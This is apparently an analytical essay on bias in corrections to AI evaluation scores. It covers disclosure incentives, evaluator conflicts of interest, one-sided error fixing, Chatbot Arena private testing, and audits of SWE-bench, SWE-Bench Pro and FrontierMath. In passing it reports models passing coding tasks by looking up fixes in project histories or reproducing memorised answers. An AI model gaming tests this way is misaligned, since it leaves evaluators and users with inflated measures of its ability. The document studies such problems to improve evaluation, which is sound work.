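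The developer is silent in 70 cases. The average true score in those cases is (50 × 60 + 10 × 40 + 10 × 50) / 70, or about 55.7, so a careful reader should treat a published 60 as 55.7 when the developer is silent. A developer that has found a true score of 50 would rather have readers assume 55.7 than admit the error, while one that has confirmed the 60 would rather prove it. Neither developers nor readers have a reason to act differently, so the silence can last indefinitely.

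The 50 developers that never looked also lose about four points of credit because others are hiding something. They would like to prove that they have nothing to hide, but they have no way to do so.

Readers can infer more from silence if they know that developers usually check. Suppose developers check 90 of the 100 evaluations. A developer that has found 50 now reports it, and only those that have found 40 keep quiet. These 18 developers are silent along with the 10 that did not check, so readers should expect an average of about 47.1 when a developer is silent. If developers checked every evaluation and everyone knew it, those with low results could no longer be mistaken for developers that had not checked, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot by asking a developer which results it has examined, even if the developer won't say what it found.

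The adjustment reverses when the developer wants a low score. If the 60 measures a dangerous ability, and developers check half the evaluations as before, they report the 40s and 50s but not the 70s and 80s. When a developer says nothing, the average is then about 64.3. A reader who doesn't know whether the developer wants a high or low score can't tell whether to adjust up or down.

The example assumes that developers are equally likely to check any result. A developer that checks only disappointing results will report only scores that are too low, even if it never conceals an error. These one-sided corrections affect the published scores in much the same way as concealment would, by an amount that depends on how often developers check.

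Later events sometimes reveal that a developer knew about an error it hadn't reported. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests that investors can infer that managers already had information when investors learn bad news on their own and the managers then produce evidence that it is less bad than feared. Suppose an evaluator discovers a grading fault itself and cuts a score from 60 to 45. The next morning, the developer sends a month-old analysis showing that the score should be 50. The evaluator should accept the analysis if it holds up, but also ask why the developer didn't send it a month earlier.

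### How developers respond to a test they can't see

Truong and colleagues study a related problem, in which developers train their models for the test and neglect everything else. They model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to perform well on all tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance, while the developer wants a high published score. Each knows about only some tasks, and the developer may know about important ones that the evaluator has never considered.

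The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the test tasks. The developer then chooses a model. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator always uses the same known tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed selection that omits some important tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society. They propose that the evaluator instead draw a task at random from a private collection. A developer that doesn't know what is in the collection has to prepare for everything that might be there, possibly including tasks the evaluator doesn't have. The result is best for society if the developer's guess about the collection matches the tasks' real importance, and the guarantee weakens as the guess moves away from it.

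A score based on one random task is very noisy, so a practical test needs many tasks. With *k* tasks per round, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, as long as the collection is much larger than *k*. But the developer sees the tasks afterwards and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If a developer knows all *N* possible tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, the loss to society after the developer has seen *m* test tasks is at most 4*B* × *m* / (*m* + *N*), where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task.

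This limit is loose. With 400 possible tasks and scores from 0 to 100, it allows a loss of about 10 points after the developer has seen 10 tasks. After 134 tasks, it exceeds 100 points, the largest possible loss, so it no longer rules out any loss.

The evaluator can counteract the leak by adding tasks for abilities it has neglected. Truong and colleagues simulated this with a pool of 400 questions and eight skills, which they derived from the answers of 48 AI test-takers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. At first, the evaluator knew only the 90 questions that involved none of four hidden skills. Without new tasks, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. When the evaluator added tasks, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which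 the researchers say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulation involved no real developers, and the researchers acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure.

Truong and colleagues use "correction" to mean adding new tasks, not a correction submitted by a developer. In their game, every score is accurate and the developer can't dispute it, so the game can't predict which errors developers will report. A higher score is also always better for the developer, so the game doesn't fit a dangerous-capability test in which the developer wants a low score.

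Handling corrections can expose an evaluator's private tasks. When a developer disputes a private task, the evaluator may have to describe it to settle the matter, which reveals the task to the developer. An evaluator that answers many such disputes should plan to replace the tasks. Some leakage happens even without disputes, because evaluators often reach the model through the developer's own servers, and Bucknall and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to keep test data from the developer.

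### What the evaluator stands to lose

Truong and colleagues assume an evaluator that cares only about society's interests. Real evaluators also have to pay salaries and get access to the next model.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how ties to AI companies can compromise an evaluator. Many evaluators are small and may come to rely on regular contracts with one company. Their staff may own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to work for one they are testing. As a warning, the paper cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

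An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. METR has described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and never received the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. Companies gave it non-public access and computing credits for its research. METR has since had far more access, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the developer still decided what to provide.

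Early access lets an evaluator's researchers study a new model before their peers do and publish their report on launch day, when it gets more attention than it would a month later. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid annoying the developer.

If an evaluator wrongly rejects a correction, the developer will complain at once, but readers who get a misleading score because the evaluator wrongly accepted one will probably never find out. An evaluator under pressure will therefore tend to accept doubtful corrections from the developer, and may hesitate to look for errors the developer hasn't reported.

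Evaluators also face pressure not to favor developers. An evaluator's reputation depends on being right, and one caught flattering a client could lose the trust that makes its reports useful. A frightening result attracts press coverage and possibly donations, so an evaluator might be slow to withdraw it. The balance of pressures varies between evaluators. For example, a government institute with its own budget has less to fear from a company than a small non-profit does.

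### What happened when auditors' pay changed in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report, though it comes from audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

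*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to the new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory hires an auditor. | The researchers assign one at random. |
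| Payment | The factory pays a price it has agreed with the auditor. | A central pool pays a flat fee that covers the measurements and a modest profit. |
| Checks | The auditor's work gets very little oversight. | An independent agency repeats a random 20% of the readings without warning. |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the auditor's pay depends on how accurate its readings are. |

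The researchers also had the agency repeat some readings under the usual system, so they could compare reports with real pollution in both groups. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

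The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or to environmental regulation in other countries.

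Like the pollution auditors, an AI evaluator that depends on the company it tests has a reason to please it. But the auditors often made numbers up, whereas disputes over AI scores are often honest disagreements about the setup. A second agency could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, but two AI evaluators might choose different harnesses and get different scores without either being wrong. Gujarat's regulator could also require factories to submit an audit and close those that refused, a power that an AI evaluator relying on voluntary access doesn't have.

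The repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. A second organisation could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's results with the original harness and budget, including results that no developer has challenged. This would catch wrong settings and broken graders whether they raised or lowered the scores, and the evaluator would know in advance that its results might be checked. It would not show whether the harness was a good choice.

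### Remedies aimed at incentives

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so that no evaluator works directly for the company it tests. AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated would come to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators who work with one company would rotate after a set period, and they could report attempts at interference through a protected channel. The fund could also pay to check corrections, so that a small evaluator would not have to give a weak answer because it couldn't afford a rerun.

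The proposal deals with money better than access, because a company could pay its share and still give its favourite evaluator more time or a better version of the model. The fund would need standard access terms to prevent this. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, along with public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

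Random assignment is harder to arrange than it was in Gujarat. Few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, and choosing at random among two or three of them would change little. Randomly assigning reviewers to disputed corrections seems more practical. Qualified reviewers from several organisations could form a panel, and a developer would not know in advance which of them would judge its complaint.

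#### A duty to report errors in both directions

An evaluator can also share its draft only on the condition that the developer reports any error it finds that changes the score by more than a stated amount, in either direction. The developer would also list the results it examined, because otherwise it could withhold an error and claim it never looked, as the numerical example shows. The evaluator should accept the same duty and publish the errors it finds itself.

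If developers have a duty to report errors, they could avoid it by not checking for them. Dahm, González and Porteiro modeled an agency that looks for withheld information and fines companies that hid it. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from gathering information.

The evaluator can choose what the developer checks, so that the developer doesn't look for errors only in disappointing results. For example, the evaluator might select 20 transcripts at random from tests whose contents it can share, and ask the developer to review all of them for faults before seeing the overall score. Tests it can't share would need a different reviewer, such as a second evaluator.

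Penalties can also discourage disclosure. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) finds that a seller discloses less often when damages for hiding information rise or when buyers become more likely to catch him. The buyers receive the damages, so they will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation when he turns out to have hidden something. The higher price makes silence more attractive to the seller.

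This effect would disappear if the fine didn't go to the readers of an AI score, who don't normally receive compensation. But Dye's calculations also imply that the fine has to be large. If a developer keeps what it gains by hiding an error and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must be more than four times the gain to leave the developer worse off on average.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) presents a model in which the risk of being sued for hiding unfavourable information leads companies to disclose favourable information less often. If the same happened in AI evaluation, a developer might stop reporting understated scores, because readers would already take its silence as a good sign. This is another reason for the duty to cover errors in both directions.

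#### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside an AI company could address the problem in Dye's model directly by seeing whether the developer examined a result and what it found. That would require access to internal test results and permission to report errors the company hasn't disclosed. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter comes close to asking for such permission. But the letter doesn't bind companies, and embedded evaluators depend more on a company's goodwill than outside evaluators do, because they need it to enter the workplace. They would therefore benefit most from the other protections, particularly outside funding and waiting periods before they can take a job at the company.

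## How one-sided corrections bias scores

If developers report only the errors that lower their scores, the published scores as a group will be too high, even if every report is true and the evaluator checks each one properly. Each corrected score is more accurate, but the errors that raised scores remain without the errors that used to offset them.

### How large the bias is

We can estimate the size of the effect with a simple model. The setup error is the published score minus the score a sound test would have given. Suppose setup errors are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Then half the scores are too high, by about 0.8*s* on average, and half are too low by the same amount. Across all scores, the overstating errors raise the average by *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*, and the understating errors lower it by the same amount.

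If developers and evaluators fix a share *a* of the understating errors and a share *b* of the overstating ones, the remaining bias is:

(1 − *b*) × *s*/√(2π) − (1 − *a*) × *s*/√(2π) = (*a* − *b*) × *s*/√(2π)

With *s* = 4 points, *s*/√(2π) is about 1.6 points. Fixing every error that understates a score and none that overstate one (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) therefore leaves the average score about 1.6 points too high. On a leaderboard of 100 models, about 50 scores would be exactly right and the other 50 would be too high by an average of 3.2 points. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the bias is about 1 point. If *a* and *b* are equal, there is no bias, even if both are small.

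If every developer contests its low scores equally hard, all the scores rise by about the same amount and the ranking hardly changes. But if one developer has staff to contest every low score and an equally good rival has none, the first gains an average lead of 1.6 points.

### When one-sided fixing still helps

One-sided fixing is better than no fixing for a reader who wants to know about a single model. Mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of the squared differences between the scores and their true values. With no fixes it is *s*², or 16. Fixing all the understating errors halves it to 8. An evaluator who refuses a sound correction because nobody has reported the opposite kind of error leaves that model's score less accurate.

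The problem appears when someone averages scores, for example to build an index from many benchmarks. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and with no fixes the mean squared error of an average of *n* scores is 16/*n*. After one-sided fixing, each score has a squared bias of 1.596², or 2.55, and a variance of 8 − 2.55, or 5.45. Averaging shrinks only the variance, so the mean squared error of the average is 2.55 + 5.45/*n*.

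| Scores averaged | Fix nothing | Fix all understating errors | Fix a random half of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

An average of five or more scores is less accurate with one-sided fixing than with no fixing. The two are equally accurate at *n* = π + 1, or about 4.1, whatever the value of *s*. The method in the last column requires the same number of corrections on average as one-sided fixing. It is just as accurate for one score and far more accurate for an average, because it leaves no bias.

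These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Setup errors average zero.** Agent tests have many ways to make a capable model fail, so their errors may mostly understate. If the average error were −2 points, still with a standard deviation of 4, fixing every understating error would change the bias from −2 to about +0.8, which is an improvement. With that spread, one-sided fixing brings the average closer to the truth whenever the original errors average more than about 1.1 points below zero.
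- **The chance of a fix does not depend on the size of the error.** Developers are more likely to notice large errors. If they fix the largest understating errors first, the bias is greater than the formula gives for the same share.
- **Errors are independent.** Scores from one harness may share a fault, and shared errors do not cancel in an average. The point at which one-sided fixing becomes worse than nothing then comes later, or never.
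- **Each fix removes the whole error and adds no new one.**

The 1.6-point figure is an illustration, so evaluators shouldn't subtract it from real leaderboard scores. They would need their own estimates of *s*, *a* and *b*, which they can get only by looking for errors in both directions.

### Reruns can raise a score when nothing is wrong

If an evaluator runs the same test five times and keeps the best result, that result will be about 1.16 standard deviations of run noise above the model's average. In the earlier example of a developer trying ten harnesses on 100 tasks, the standard deviation was 5 points. At that level of noise, keeping the best of five runs adds about 5.8 points to the score, in addition to any bias from fixing setup errors.

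An evaluator can cause a smaller bias without ever choosing the higher score. Suppose a developer knows roughly what its model should score and asks for a rerun whenever the result is lower, and the evaluator always publishes the new score. Only low results get a second draw, which raises the average by 0.40 standard deviations, or 2 points in this example. The bias comes from the choice of which scores to rerun, so it occurs even under the seemingly strict rule of always accepting the new result.

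### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about picking the best of several results concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the contests between them.

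*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers tested many unreleased variants of a model, saw the ratings privately and published only the variant they chose. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

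To test the effect, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on how much a provider gains from testing many variants. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. This is a good objection because the spread determines the size of the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it said would fade as new users voted on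 the released model.

LMArena also replied, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a provider that picks the best of several results benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points to the score on average. Choosing the best of 27 would add about 21. More votes would make each rating less noisy and the gain smaller, which may explain why LMArena's figure is lower.

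Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena said that helping providers find their best model is good. A provider that releases the variant people prefer has earned that part of its higher rating. New votes can separate that part from luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. For example, if luck makes a model's rating 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, the rating would still be about 6.6 points too high after another 2,000.

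Providers may also benefit from private testing in a way that fresh votes cannot undo, because they see the users' prompts and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the gain does not carry over directly to human votes.

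#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena agreed to neither. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

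Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, covers more cases but is less exact. Arena marks any score based on votes from before release as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. Once it starts testing a public model, it does not stop, and it publishes the score. However, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model.

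Readers can see from the label that a score may fall, but not how many variants the provider tried. Willison objected to the operator's first reply for this reason. If the scores of discarded variants stay hidden, providers still have an incentive to submit many, and readers learn less about how well each company builds models.

### What OpenAI's audits of coding tests looked for

Arena's providers chose among scores. An auditor looking for faults in a benchmark can also produce a one-sided result, depending on which tasks they examine.

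SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from public code projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and remove those with faults. OpenAI said these faults could make models look less capable than they are.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported a new audit. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

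| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details that the description does not mention. | 35.5% | Correct solutions fail. |
| The tests check for extra functions that the description does not request. | 18.8% | Correct solutions fail. |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Varies or unstated |

One problem asked for a feature in a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model could build the feature correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

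The audit is strong evidence that the benchmark marks good work as wrong, but it provides very little evidence about false passes, where the tests accept a bad solution. Such tests make a problem easier to pass, so o3 would probably have passed it every time, and OpenAI's selection rule would then have left it out. The sample could reveal some false passes, because o3 had solved some of the 138 problems in some attempts, but it cannot show how common they are among the 362 problems that nobody reviewed. The 59.4% applies only to the reviewed problems. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

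An evaluator who repaired the benchmark using only this list could overstate scores. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Removing those 82 raises its score from 80% to 88.3% (369 of 418). If 18 of the remaining passes are false, the correct score is 84.0% (351 of 418).

OpenAI did look separately for one cause of inflated scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that the model had seen the answers in training. It then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. The audit therefore covered errors in both directions but measured only those that understated scores. OpenAI could not say how many points memorisation had added, so it was right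 to stop reporting scores on the benchmark instead of publishing corrected ones.

#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers independently examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

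This search was more balanced. OpenAI wanted passes to reflect complete solutions and failures to reflect real limits, and it counted tests that let incomplete solutions through. The agents judged this the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. The gap suggests that false passes are harder to spot than false failures, at least for AI reviewers.

But OpenAI reviewed only the tasks that its filter had flagged, so the audit does not show how many faults remain in the other 445. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider checked the whole set and concluded that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This does not contradict OpenAI's figure of about 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

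Other organisations found inflated scores by examining successful runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found in an audit that 63% of the successful solutions by one version of Claude Opus 4.8 came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

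Counting every looked-up solution as a failure would have reduced the score to about 32%. The rerun gave 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve many of those tasks without looking up the answer. A false pass doesn't show whether the model can solve the task, so evaluators should rerun such tasks with the loophole closed where they can, just as they would rerun a task that failed because a server crashed.

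### How Epoch AI revised FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A model submits an exact answer, and a program compares it with the reference answer. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

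Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the rankings stayed similar. A balanced search for errors could have raised every score, just as a one-sided search could, because an error in a reference answer nearly always lowers scores. A model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and one that reasons badly is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the reference answer.

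It is less clear whether Epoch's search was balanced. Its May notice describes a review of FrontierMath as a whole, unlike OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which started from problems that a model had failed. But neither of Epoch's notices explains how the AI review decided which problems to flag. If it looked for problems where strong models disagreed with the reference answer, it would have missed those where a model matched the reference by guessing or by repeating the author's mistake. Epoch could settle the question by publishing the method and the number of errors in each direction.

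When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, it reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. It also offered rewards to people who found more. The later review found an error rate eight times as high. The collection had grown by then, and the two reviews may have counted errors differently, but the earlier reviewers probably also missed many. Random sampling prevents bias in the choice of problems, but reviewers can still overlook errors in the problems they check.

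Developers whose models Epoch tests also have unequal opportunities to find errors in FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had exclusive access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. It could check those reference answers directly, while a rival could only suspect a mistake. Nothing in Epoch's notices suggests that OpenAI's complaints led to the revision. Still, when only one company can see the problems, evaluators should not wait for developers to find errors.

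Epoch also uses the problems it withholds to look for inflated scores. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those Epoch had held back. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so neither is evidence that having the solutions helped the model.

### How to search for errors in both directions

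The most useful countermeasure is to audit a random sample of passes as well as failures. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers check 50 passes and 50 failures chosen at random. They find that 3 of the passes and 10 of the failures are wrong. False failures are more than three times as common in the sample, but the full set has four times as many passes as failures. Applying the sample error rates to all 500 tasks gives about 24 false passes and 20 false failures, which lowers the total from 400 to about 396. Reviewing only the failures would have raised it to about 420.

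The estimate is rough, since with 3 false passes in 50, the true number among all 400 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66. The evaluator should use such a sample to decide whether a full review is worthwhile, rather than publish 396 as the new score. For OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewing a random 60 of the 362 unexamined problems would have taken 360 more expert reviews, on top of at least 828 for the 138 examined problems. If 5% of the unexamined problems accepted bad solutions, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

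Evaluators also need to apply each fix to every model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* shows how easily a fix can reach only one. After timeouts disrupted its automated test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the model scored 31%, beating the previous record of 19%. Epoch properly labelled the result as a manual run, but if timeouts had also lowered an older model's score, that score would have gone uncorrected. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a more consistent approach. When Arena redefined a measure of how reliably models use the command line, it announced that many models' scores had shifted and promised recalculated scores for its public datasets.

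Regrading stored answers takes little work, but changing the prompt or harness means rerunning every model. If some older models are no longer available, the evaluator can leave their scores in the old version of the table, where all the scores at least have the same faults.

To avoid bias from reruns, the evaluator should decide in advance how many runs to do and publish their average. Five runs cost five times as much as one. In the earlier example, averaging five runs would reduce the noise from 5 points to about 2.2, while publishing only the best score would add 5.8 points of bias. A strict limit could prevent the evaluator from repeating a run that broke, so the evaluator should also define in advance what counts as a broken run. It might discard any run in which more than 2% of the calls to the model time out, whether the score is high or low.

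As in MLPerf, rivals could look for errors that a developer prefers to ignore. Cursor's audit exposed inflated scores for a competitor's model, though its own model's score fell too. If rivals raised the share of overstating errors that get fixed from 10% to 50%, while developers continued to fix 80% of the understating ones, the bias calculated earlier would fall from about 1.1 points to 0.5. But rivals cannot examine private tasks or another company's confidential transcripts, and giving them access would leak both. They also have little interest in models that don't threaten them, so mid-table scores may get no scrutiny. An evaluator could limit each company to a few objections per release and require the same evidence that it asks of a developer defending its own model.

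Finally, the evaluator should log all corrections, including those it rejects and those that lower a score. Suppose 18 of 20 accepted corrections raised scores. If errors in both directions were equally common and equally likely to be found, a split at least this favourable to developers would occur only about once in 5,000 times. The imbalance might still have an innocent explanation, as it probably did for FrontierMath's wrong reference answers, but it is a reason to review passes next. Keeping the log takes staff time, and publishing it may reveal something about private tasks, so the public version may have to give only the direction, size and reason for each change.

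## Corrections to dangerous-capability and safeguard results

The direction of an error matters more in a test for dangerous abilities than on a coding leaderboard, where a score five points too high does about as much harm as one five points too low. If a dangerous-capability score is too low, a company may release a model that helps criminals break into computer networks. If the score is too high, the company may delay a harmless model or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Missing a danger is usually worse and harder to undo.

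When checks confirm that a test understated a dangerous ability, the evaluator should raise its risk estimate and promptly take provisional action. When a developer claims that a test overstated the ability, or that an attack on the model's safeguards was unrealistically strong, the evaluator should ask for more proof before changing its conclusion. METR's 2024 guidelines similarly set a higher bar for discounting successes than for discounting failures.

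### What a missed danger costs

Suppose a company's safety policy requires extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, and a missed danger costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Call the cost of a false alarm 1, and let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. If the company treats the model as below the threshold, its expected loss is 10*p*, because it loses 10 whenever the model is really above. If it treats the model as above, its expected loss is 1 − *p*. Treating the model as below is the cheaper choice only when

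10*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/11, or about 9%.

If a missed danger costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, the limit is 1/(*R* + 1):

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Treat the model as below the threshold only if *p* is under |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The factor of ten is only an illustration. An evaluator can't find the right ratio by testing models, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to risk. The government or company responsible for the release should set the ratio, preferably before anyone has seen a score, and the evaluator should estimate *p*.

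### One model before and after a correction

Suppose the threshold is a true score of 50% on 100 hacking tasks, and a model scores 40%. Luck alone moves such a score by about five points from run to run, so the evaluator might represent its uncertainty with a bell curve centred on 40% with a standard deviation of five points. That gives a 2.3% chance that the true score is above 50%.

The evaluator then discovers that its harness was cutting off the model's instructions. It repairs the fault, and the score rises to 46%.

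| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40% | 46% |
| Probability that the true score is above 50% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Expected loss if the company treats the model as below | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Expected loss if the company treats the model as above | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Cheaper choice | Treat as below | Treat as above |

The evaluator's best estimate is still below the threshold, but the chance of a missed danger is now too high to ignore. The evaluator should tell the developer and any government institute relying on the result that it no longer considers the model safely below the threshold. The developer can then delay the release, limit who may use the model or add the stricter safeguards. These measures should have a review date, or they may become permanent because nobody looks at them again.

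Further testing could allow the company to treat the model as below the threshold again. After a single run, only a score below about 43.3% would bring the probability under 9%. But if the evaluator runs the repaired test four times and the average is again 46%, the standard deviation of that average is only 2.5 points, and the probability falls to about 5.5%.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that assessors focus reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An evaluator who follows this advice should average the results of all the runs. But reruns won't fix a weak harness, since every run has the same weakness.

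#### Claims that the evaluator hasn't checked yet

The same calculation shows how confident the evaluator needs to be in a claim before acting on it. Suppose the published score is 40%, and someone reports that a sound test would give 54%. If the report is right, the model has a 79% chance of being above the threshold. The company should treat the model as above the threshold once the report has about a 9% chance of being right.

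In the reverse case, the published score is 54%, and the developer says a broken grader inflated it from 40%. The company should keep treating the model as above the threshold until there is about a 91% chance that the developer is right.

A 9% chance is a low threshold, and an evaluator can't issue a warning over every rumour. It should still require evidence it can check, such as a transcript of the model completing a task it had supposedly failed. But it can warn the people who rely on the score before testing the change on other models or finishing its statistical comparison.

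### Objections to unequal treatment

Exaggerating risk does harm too. Strict safeguards can hinder medical researchers, and also security staff who look for weaknesses before criminals find them. Repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore warnings. Evaluators should count these harms when they set the ratio. If a missed danger is only twice as harmful as a false alarm, the limit rises from 9% to 33%, and many more models can go ahead without extra measures.

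Deeper access would reduce the need for this trade-off. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce both missed dangers and overestimates of danger, because evaluators with more time and information can rerun tests and put the results in context.

Another objection is that a developer may overstate its model's abilities for publicity, for example by claiming a higher score on a hacking test to look like the industry leader. An evaluator that accepted every such claim would be advertising the developer's model. The evaluator can avoid this by recommending precautions without publishing the higher score. In the earlier example, it would leave 40% in its report until it had reproduced the developer's 54%. The prospect of a delayed release may deter a developer that only wants publicity, but a company that already has strict safeguards would lose little by exaggerating.

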